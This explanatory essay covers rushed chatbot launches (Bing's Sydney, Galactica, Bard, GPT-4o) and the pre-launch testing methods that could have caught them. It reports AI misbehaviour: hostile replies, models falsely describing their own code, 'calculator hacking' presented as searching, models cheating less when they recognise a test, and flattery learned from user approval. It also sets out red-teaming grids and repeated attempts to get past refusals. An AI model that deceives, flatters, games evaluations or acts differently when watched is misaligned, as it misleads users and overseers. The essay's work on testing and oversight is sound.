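Microsoft, by contrast, had a chatbot that was ahead of Google's and wanted to use the lead. Early users of the new Bing found that it could become hostile or declare its love for them, and that it sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. After the first week, Microsoft wrote in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company explained that very long sessions can confuse the model. A chatbot receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so one strange reply makes the next one more likely.

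Microsoft then capped conversations at five questions per session and 50 per day. When it announced the cap, Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answer within five questions and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Quick fixes like this make early release attractive. The cap took little work, reached every user at once and barely affected people who wanted to search. Those who enjoyed long conversations objected, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six and 60 and planned to raise them further, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

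Microsoft might have found the fault in its Sydney chatbot before launch, because users had complained about a version it tried in India. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes posts on Microsoft's own support forum in which one user reported being called "irrelevant and doomed" and another wanted the bot removed or completely fixed. The customer-service representative who answered didn't seem to know which product they meant. Microsoft later wrote that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

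Fortune (2023) dates the first complaint to 23 November 2022 but could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic. They probably were, because a forger would have had to guess the chatbot's code name and manner more than two months in advance.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, had written that Sydney ran in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the Indian trial used "earlier models" and that its results helped shape the new Bing. Matsakis faults executives for forgetting Tay, though not for failing to read a few forum posts.

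The launch of Bing's chatbot was premature. After Tay, Microsoft had good reason to expect users to provoke a chatbot, and a tester could have found this fault by chatting with it for an hour. If Microsoft had waited, it would have lost part of its lead over Google, which mattered to the company but hardly to people using Bing. Microsoft did limit the damage by releasing the chatbot first as a preview to people who had signed up.

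### Galactica and ChatGPT

The same fault may end one product and barely affect another. Meta trained Galactica, its model for scientific writing, on data that included 48 million scientific papers. It promised that the model could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users quickly got plausible falsehoods from it, including a fake study, mentioned by Matsakis, on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took down the public demo on 17 November 2022, after three days.

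ChatGPT appeared two weeks later and also produced confident falsehoods. Within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to VentureBeat.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica made things up less often than other models because Meta had trained it on scientific literature. She offered no figures and was defending her own company's work. But if she was roughly right, the number of errors can't explain why Galactica failed and the other product succeeded. She attributed the failure to people judging a research project as a finished product that would write their papers.

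Meta had encouraged that expectation with its list of promises. OpenAI, by contrast, said in its announcement that ChatGPT tended to invent things and that fixing this would be "challenging". The two products also had different users. Scientists can spot a false citation and care a great deal about it, whereas many people asked ChatGPT for poems and jokes, where an invented fact does little harm.

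More testing alone would not have saved Galactica, because in 2022 nobody knew how to stop language models from making things up. Meta could have waited for a solution, but that might have taken years. It would have done better to promise less and give fewer people access. Pineau said much the same: "If I was to do it today, we would just manage the release."

When Meta released its next major model, Llama, in February 2023, it asked researchers to fill in a form before they could download it. A week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Early release is much riskier for a model that people can download, because the company cannot patch copies on other people's computers. The Conversation notes that even Galactica's code remained available after the demo closed.

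### Warnings before launch

Managers received warnings before several launches, according to press investigations. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, quotes screenshots of an internal discussion about Bard. One employee who had tested it called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba-diving answers "would likely result in serious injury or death". According to Digital Trends, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in February 2023 and asked colleagues not to launch it, and scores of others agreed. The next month Jen Gennai, Google's head of AI governance, reportedly overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready.

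Google replied that it continued to "invest in teams that work on applying our AI principles to our technology", quoted in HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless*. That statement doesn't address the risk evaluation. In 2024, an anonymous former employee said that managers had overridden Bard's reviewers. Google dismissed this as one person's view, but Bloomberg's report makes the claim more credible.

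OpenAI, which supplied the model behind Bing, advised Microsoft to move more slowly because the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in a June 2023 Ars Technica article (reproduced by the Hong Kong security centre HKCERT). The chatbot did go on to give such answers. OpenAI was not a neutral adviser, though, since it competed with Bing for users, and it had itself just released a chatbot with known faults. Some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing of ChatGPT's launch. In the reply that Ars Technica printed, Microsoft's spokesperson did not deny the warning but defended releasing tools with guardrails "so we can get feedback, continue to learn, and quickly improve these tools".

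The trial in India now looks worse for Microsoft than it did in 2023. Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up a joint safety board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and that the board reviewed GPT-4, the model later used in Bing. But Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found that Microsoft had tried GPT-4 on Indian Bing users in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed the model after the trial had begun. Microsoft first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, and later confirmed that they had. If the complaints of November 2022 came from GPT-4, they concerned a product very close to the one Microsoft launched in February, and the "earlier models" explanation is much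 weaker.

OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, into one week before the model's launch in May 2024, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post anonymously. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of OpenAI's safety teams and resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

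OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week had been enough to complete the tests and that the company was rethinking its approach. He also said managers had agreed in April that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Other companies could copy this precaution, which allowed OpenAI to keep its launch date without releasing the new version.

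Leaked warnings need some caution, because any large company has employees who oppose a launch, and journalists are much more likely to hear about their objections if the launch goes badly. The warnings about Bard and Bing are good evidence because they described the actual fault. The complaints about GPT-4o concerned a rushed process, and employees had expected the model to pass. They are evidence that a launch date can determine how long testing takes, but not that the shorter tests missed anything. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to release an update that flattered users, despite some testers' doubts, is a closer parallel to Bard.

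### What a failure costs the company

The fall in Alphabet's shares after the Bard advertisement is the best-known example of an AI failure that cost a company money. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023. Its shares fell by as much as 9% during the day, according to The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google’s chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023), and closed down 7.4%, according to The Motley Fool Australia's *How an AI demo erased $140 billion from Alphabet stock* (2023).

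One wrong answer about astronomy probably did not cause the entire $100 billion fall in Google's market value. Google also held an event that day that disappointed investors, and The EastAfrican's report links the fall to fears that the company was losing ground to Microsoft, whose shares rose by about 3%. Investors seem to have worried at least as much that Google was behind as that it was careless. A manager watching the share price could reasonably have concluded that Google needed to move faster. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later.

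The fall in Alphabet's share price also did not directly cost Google money. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and the company loses little if those expectations soon recover. Even after the fall, Alphabet's shares were 11.5% higher than at the start of the year. In 2022 they had lost about 40% without any chatbot scandal.

The market's reaction to Gemini's historical pictures was smaller. Alphabet's shares fell by a little over 4% on Monday 26 February 2024, the second trading day after Google's pause. They had more than recovered by late April, when strong quarterly results lifted the company's market value above $2 trillion. The results don't measure whether the pictures put users off, but they show that any lasting damage was too small to stand out in the accounts of a company that size.

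Microsoft's experience is harder to interpret, because launching early brought a modest penalty and a modest reward, smaller than the company had hoped. Bing as a whole reached 100 million daily users in March 2023, the month after the Sydney scandal. But by that summer the chatbot was nowhere near as successful as ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Ars Technica.

ChatGPT probably influenced other companies more than any of these failures did. OpenAI had openly released a chatbot that made things up, and it became one of the fastest-growing services in history. Its success is a less reliable precedent than it seems, since other companies released flawed chatbots without any such success. But a possible gain of 100 million users can easily outweigh a few expected weeks of bad press. Scandals will deter large companies only if they do far more damage than they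 have so far, or if they threaten the managers who choose the launch date.

### What companies learn from public use

Companies have a better argument for early release than profit, which is that some alignment work has to happen after release. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired in June 2023 that the company had built a "safety harness" for Sydney but could not do all the work in the laboratory. In his view, developers have to align a model "in the world and not in some simulation".

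Research on software gives some support to early release. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a 2012 model by Jiang and colleagues in which a company keeps testing after release. Releasing earlier may then make sense even with more bugs, and the product can still fail less often over its lifetime because testers keep finding faults while people use it. Software producers also rely increasingly on customers' error reports to find defects, according to August and Niculescu's *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (2013).

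Some faults are too rare to find in laboratory tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a company needs a number of conversations equal to about three divided by the fault's frequency. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 therefore requires 30,000 conversations, which 3,000 volunteers could supply by having ten each. A fault that occurs in one in a million requires three million, which very few companies could arrange without launching. A public launch also reveals uses that nobody planned for, such as the long, personal conversations people had with Bing.

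But Nadella's argument doesn't fit Sydney well. The chatbot's hostility appeared in a limited trial, and Microsoft missed it because nobody who understood the complaints passed them on. A company that doesn't read feedback from a small trial has little reason to expect to learn more from a bigger one. A few paid testers could also have asked Sydney fifteen questions in a row.

User reports are also limited to the faults people notice. Someone whom a chatbot calls irrelevant and doomed knows at once that something has gone wrong, but someone who gets plausible, false advice about scuba diving may not discover the error until they are diving. Public use is therefore better for catching rude answers than dangerous ones, although the dangerous ones matter more.

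Users also suffer much of the harm from this learning, often without having agreed to it. The Indian users of Bing did not know they were trying out GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online. Microsoft did not initially reveal the trial. The obvious remedy is to ask for volunteers and tell them about the known faults. Matsakis similarly argues that companies needn't withdraw every chatbot that misbehaves, but should talk openly about its shortcomings and how they made it. Disclosure does little for bystanders, such as someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, so the case for learning in public is weakest where the likely victims aren't users.

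### Products that companies held back

Companies do sometimes wait. Google's researchers declined to release the image model Imagen in 2022, and the company held back LaMDA until the release of ChatGPT led it to reconsider. OpenAI withheld some of GPT-4o's multimedia features at launch to continue its safety work, and gave up less this way than it would have by delaying the whole product.

The LaMDA case suggests that concern for reputation doesn't keep companies cautious for long when they face competition. Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant whom Matsakis quotes, calls it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies to make great financial sacrifices that the law doesn't require, and he wants new laws instead.

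Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, is the main recent counterexample. In April 2026 it delayed the general release of a model called Mythos because its leaders feared that people would use it to break into computer systems. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, it first gave the model only to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so they could develop and share defences. The delay made economic sense because Anthropic could not have repaired the damage from a wave of break-ins by changing its model the next day, and supplying some large companies straight away reduced the cost of waiting.

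## Testing before launch: what it can find and what it will miss

Testing usually starts with written rules for how the product should behave and ends with someone deciding whether the results are good enough. In between, staff run a fixed set of requests, try to make the product misbehave, and let some outsiders use it. These steps find different kinds of faults, so a company that skips one leaves the public to find the faults that step would have caught.

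### Written rules

A tester can't mark an answer wrong without knowing what a right one would be. The right answer is obvious for a sum but not for a picture of a doctor, so the company has to decide what counts as right before anyone starts testing.

Writing the rule down can expose a fault before there is a product to test. Suppose a draft reads, "If the request doesn't mention gender or ethnicity, vary both." A colleague who spends ten minutes looking for requests where the rule fails will probably think of popes or Viking raiders, and the team can add an exception.

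Rules also expose design choices, such as whether an image generator should draw a Black founding father of the United States if the user explicitly asks for one. The user presumably knows the history, but other people may see the picture without the request. If nobody with authority decides, each tester will go by personal taste, and the company will learn from news coverage how its product handles such requests.

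Many rules are too vague to test. With "Be respectful," for example, almost any answer can be defended. A quick check is to give two people the same 20 outputs and ask which ones break the rule. If they disagree about five of them, the rule needs revising.

A company may also write a clear rule and then not measure whether the product follows it. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company measured how often a new model noticed tests but gave little or no estimate of how noticing changed its behaviour.

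### Offline evaluations

An offline evaluation run before launch uses the same requests every time, so the company can compare each new version with the last and see whether an old fault has returned. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) assigns these tests to known risks and adds monitoring and adversarial auditing to find other problems.

Large sets of answers are usually graded by another language model. Human graders make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running a benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and skimming the few answers that the automatic grader had marked as cheating. They looked like grader errors, but a closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had given false descriptions of its own code.

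*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the main weaknesses of pre-launch evaluations. The test set may be too narrow to include the requests that cause trouble. It also usually contains more difficult or hostile requests than normal use does, so the failure rate in testing is a poor guide to the failure rate after launch. The model may also notice that it is being tested.

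The second weakness was serious. OpenAI keeps a set of real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common among users after a new model's release, and checked whether results on this set had correctly predicted a rise or fall. The predictions were right in 54% of cases, barely better than chance. The comparison is small, since the set covers only nine kinds of banned content. Still, it suggests that testing a model on old failures can show whether a particular fault has come back without showing whether the public will see it more or less often.

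### A test grid for an image generator

A small evaluation can be very effective if the team chooses its requests systematically. The grid below sorts requests for pictures of people by whether they name an ethnic group and whether the scene is from everyday life or from history.

| | Everyday scene | Historical scene |
|---|---|---|
| **No group named** | "A doctor with a patient", "two football players". Correct result: people vary from picture to picture | "A pope", "a German soldier in 1943". Correct result: people match the historical record |
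| **Group named** | "A white family at dinner", "a Black family at dinner". Correct result: the model draws both | "White soldiers in the American Civil War", "Black soldiers in the American Civil War". Correct result: the model draws both |

With ten requests in each cell and four pictures per request, a tester has 160 pictures to look at, which takes an hour or two.

Gemini would probably have done well on prompts for everyday scenes that named no group, since Google had tuned it for these. A team that had worried for years about too little variety in the people shown would naturally test these prompts first and be pleased with the result.

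Testers would have found the false pictures by requesting historical scenes without naming a group. Even if only one request in five had produced an obviously wrong picture, ten requests would have had an 89% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The real error rate was probably much higher.

The requests in the bottom row would have exposed the uneven refusals. They come in pairs that differ only in the group they name, so the tester can count refusals for each group. Six refusals out of ten for white people and none for Black people would be unlikely to happen by chance. Smaller differences take more requests to detect. If the model refused 20% of requests for one group and 5% for another, the tester would need about 75 requests per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

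The grid has gaps. It would not have caught Gemini's unlikely images of Australians, because it has no column for places. A full grid also grows very quickly as features are added. Five features with four values each give 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen requests are enough to include every pair of values from different features at least once. Many faults need only two values to occur together, as Gemini's historical one did when a request named no group and asked for a historical scene.

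The same grid would not have caught Tay's faults. Microsoft could have turned it into chatbot questions about doctors, popes, and white and Black soldiers, and Tay might have answered all 40 acceptably on the morning of its launch. Every request in the grid comes from someone who wants a good answer, but Tay's users dictated slurs to it.

### Red teaming

Red teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail, covers this kind of user. A red team for Tay could have made its own grid, crossing ways of asking (a direct question, dictation, role-play, a question with a false premise) with the content it wanted to get (a slur, a threat, praise of Hitler, a lie about a living person). Ten wordings for each of the 16 combinations would make 160 attempts.

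To find out whether abuse from some users changed Tay's answers to others, the team would have needed a before-and-after test, such as asking 30 ordinary questions, sending Tay several thousand hostile messages, and then asking the same questions again from a new account. That many messages are easy to produce today. For *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances.

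Testers should also send each request many times. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass. An attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request works reliably.

Red teaming doesn't measure how often ordinary users will see a fault. A determined search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, as Jones and colleagues point out, and it can miss common ones by testing the wrong kind of request. So the company also has to judge how likely a user is to encounter each failure and how bad it would be. A strange sentence that takes 10,000 automated attempts to produce may be tolerable in a search engine, but instructions for a nerve agent are not tolerable at that rate, because the person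 who wants them will make the attempts.

### What a clean test result proves

If a team sends 3,000 independent test requests and sees no failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the product fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 requests. If the product fails with probability p on each request, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

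That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of users' requests. The table assumes ten million requests a day.

| Clean tests | Failure rate still possible | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or zero, but the tests alone can't show this. To be 95% confident of less than one failure a day, the team would need to run 30 million tests without a failure, as many requests as the public sends in three days. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, according to Jones and colleagues, while the largest models receive billions a day from the public.

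Even these limits are too optimistic, because the rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what users will send. A team that makes 3,000 requests by filling names and places into 30 templates has run closer to 30 tests, and even if all 30 pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 in 10.

Users' requests aren't independent either, because people copy the ones that fail. A request that one person in ten million would think of, and that fails half the time, might at first cause one failure every two days. If somebody then posts a screenshot and 100,000 people try the same words the next day, there will be 50,000 failures, five times the limit of 10,000 a day that 3,000 clean tests seemed to imply. A random sample of 3,000 requests would have had about a 0.03% chance of including this one. Copying probably explains some of Tay's trouble, since "repeat after me" was easy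 to pass on and worked for everyone.

Companies can find faults with far fewer requests than random sampling needs if they test risky kinds of requests more heavily. Suppose 1% of requests are for historical scenes, and the product gets 10% of those wrong and everything else right. The overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so a random test needs about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. A tester who sends only historical requests needs about 30. To estimate the overall failure rate, the team multiplies the rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of real use and adds up the results. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare, severe failures. Targeted testing works only if someone has thought of the risky kind of request in advance.

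### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Clean tests contain more information than the 3/n rule uses. Two requests may both have produced harmless answers, though one would produce a harmful answer once in 20 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues measure this difference by estimating, for each test request, the probability that the model's answer will show the fault, which they call the elicitation probability. They can do this by sampling many answers or, for one specific harmful sentence, by calculating the probability the model assigns to each of its words.

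They then look only at the riskiest requests and ask how the risk of the worst one grows with the number of requests. An invented example shows the pattern they found. In 1,000 test requests, let the cut-off for the riskiest 1% be a failure probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the cut-off for the riskiest 0.1% one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so the team divided it by 1.5 when it went from the worst request in 100 to the worst in 1,000. If the pattern continues, each further tenfold increase in requests divides the exponent by 1.5 again:

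| Number of requests | Failure probability of the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A beta test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found no harmful answers here, but a set of 100,000 requests probably includes one that produces a harmful answer about once every 60 times it is sent.

The method uses the ten riskiest test requests. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that are at least as risky. It then fits a straight line and extends it. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores will follow one of three patterns, one of which is a straight line on this plot. The researchers had reasons to expect that pattern, but their main evidence is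 that the line fits.

Forecasts of misuse that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested for this question, the smallest being 100 requests, the figure was 72%. Underestimating risk is the worse error in a safety test, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

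Forecasts can be off by a factor of ten. When the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true rate may be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, so forecasts are more useful for deciding where to test further than for approving a launch. They can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

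The forecasts depend on users sending the same kinds of requests as the testers, and the study did not examine what happens if they don't. It also did not test the method at the scale of a real launch, because checking a forecast about a billion requests requires sending a billion requests. Its most realistic experiment required at least a million answers to cover 10,000 requests. That effort makes sense for dangerous chemicals, but it would be wasted on a fault as obvious as Gemini's.

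### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI also makes tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues pick random conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off just after a user's message. The new model then writes the next answer. An automatic audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. After the launch, the team counts the known kinds again in real conversations to see how accurate its predictions were.

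The team tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, one of these releases, it finalized its predictions before looking at the real results, although it had improved its software after the release. In one comparison, replaying conversations got 92% of directions right, while the old set of difficult requests got 54%. Most of the predicted failure rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

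The replay method can also be compared with assuming that rates won't change from one model to the next. It predicted rates more accurately than this assumption for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most of its advantage came from the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, of which it predicted 8 more accurately. Companies test mainly to catch such changes, so this result is reasonable but not overwhelming.

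The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. It attributes most of this error to differences between its test software and the live product. It calculates that with a perfect copy of the live product, its largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Testing a slightly different product can therefore give badly wrong estimates, even with perfectly realistic requests.

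On the other hand, calculator hacking had first appeared unexpectedly in an earlier model, GPT-5.1. When the team later audited replayed conversations for that model, it found the behaviour. This is only one example, and a fairly common fault, but a list of known risks can't catch this kind of problem.

Replaying old conversations can't show what people will do with a new feature. It is also likely to miss very rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. A company with no earlier product has no conversations of its own to replay, but it can use public ones. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data.

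### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same in a test as it does with users. That assumption was safe for Tay but is less safe for the newest models, which can often tell a test from real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-launch tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

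A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. But most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The giveaways were often simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

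The evidence is mixed on whether the model then behaves differently, which is what matters for a launch. peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line that told the model the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative, and the result comes from one artificial task.

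OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests with the same models making similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. This may explain part of peralice's result, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured. The two studies also used different companies' models.

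So a company can't assume that its model behaves better in tests than in use and lower the score to correct for it. According to cheema, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Those figures don't give the direction or size of the effect, so nobody can tell from them whether the model is safer or less safe than its test results indicate.

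More realistic tests help. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones. For the same reason, AISI has built a tool that imitates real working conditions. OpenAI has also begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use.

In many embarrassing launches, it matters little whether the model can recognize a test. If a hidden instruction adds variety to every picture of a pope, testers who ask for one will get the same kind of picture as the public. Recognition matters most for faults that a model can avoid, such as cheating on a task or deceiving a user, and least for mistakes that it cannot detect.

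### Trials with outside users

A trial with outside users can reveal unplanned uses, and it can also find ordinary faults because people make such varied requests. If 1,000 people each ask an image generator for ten pictures, and only 1% of the requests are for historical scenes, there are still about 100 chances to notice an error such as a wrongly drawn pope.

The 3/n rule can understate the risk when each volunteer sends many requests, because one person's requests resemble each other. If 2,000 volunteers send 30 requests each and report no failure, applying the rule to all 60,000 requests gives a limit of 1 in 20,000. But if the fault depends on a habit, such as talking to a chatbot for hours, n is the 2,000 people, and up to about one person in 670 could still have the habit that triggers it. Among a million users, that would be about 1,500 people.

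Volunteers also tend to want the product to work. The people who attacked Tay came because it was public and they had an audience, so a quiet trial would not have attracted them. The company would have to recruit hostile users separately and pay them for the failures they found. A trial also samples only the requests people make while it runs, so it will miss the ones they make after an election is called or a war begins.

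Complaints can also go unread, as they did when Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot in India. A trial needs someone assigned to read complaints and, with the volunteers' permission, a sample of the conversations that nobody complained about.

### A person who can stop the launch

The people who find faults usually can't stop a launch, and the people who can stop it usually have a deadline to meet. That is why a named person is given the power to block the launch, even though that person doesn't find the faults. If everyone shares the decision, each can assume that someone else has looked at the bad result.

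A person who can block a launch may still let a faulty product through, as Google's head of AI governance reportedly did with Bard. The risk is greatest if that person reports to the product's manager, or decides what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

A remedy is to agree in writing, before testing, which failures block the launch and at what rate. The limits should depend on the harm. A company might accept an image generator that refuses 1 in 100 harmless requests, but not one that makes a sexual picture of a real person once in 100,000 attempts. Showing that the generator meets the second limit requires 300,000 tests without a failure, so the team needs to know the limit well before the launch date.

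A rule of "no failures allowed" rewards teams for testing less, because a shorter test is easier to pass. A product that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 requests but only a 5% chance of passing one of 3,000. The rule therefore has to specify the number of tests as well as the number of failures allowed. It should also require new requests after each repair, because once engineers have repaired the product until it passes a particular set, that set is no longer a fair sample of the requests it will receive.

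Saying no to a launch is easier when there is something else to release, such as OpenAI's fallback for GPT-4o or an image generator that doesn't draw people. The person deciding can then hold back what failed testing and still meet the launch date.

That person will also make better decisions with a record of past predictions. If the testers write down the failure rate they expect and check it after each launch, as Williams and colleagues did, their manager can see how far to trust their forecasts. A team whose last five forecasts were too low by a factor of 20 needs a much larger margin of safety than one that is usually off by a factor of two.

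## Changing a live product: GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's extremist posts

An update to a chatbot is a launch, although companies often treat it as maintenance. It can change the answers every user gets, and it reaches them all without a new product's usual slow start. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Within days the company was reversing the update because the chatbot flattered people excessively. That July, xAI changed code around Grok one night and had to stop the chatbot from posting the next afternoon.

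### How users' approval became flattery

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the main step of post-training. The model writes answers to a request, and the company scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model's behavior depends on which signals the company uses and how it weights them.

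The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But people also press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

In an example with invented scores, a user asks whether a café that serves soggy cereal is a good business idea, and the model writes an honest answer and a flattering one.

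| Answer | Primary signal | Users' approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The flattering answer scores higher when approval counts for more than 37.5% of the total. Near that point, a small change in the weighting reverses what the model learns from this request and thousands like it.

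The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have made the model too flattering. The invented scores can show the same effect. Suppose each of three changes moves 15 percentage points of weight from the primary signal to approval. After any two changes, approval counts for 30% and the honest answer still scores higher, but after all three it counts for 45% and the flattering answer does. OpenAI's real changes were of different kinds and can't simply be added up, but a company that tests each change separately can miss a fault that appears only when they are combined.

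### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing the combined update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

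OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch. These dealt mainly with malicious users, such as someone looking for help with a weapon, whereas flattery harms people who ask innocent questions. The company also had some tests for made-up facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

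This result was almost useless as a check for flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to judge it, so a version that had learned to flatter them would do better in the test. To notice the problem, the company needed a measure that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

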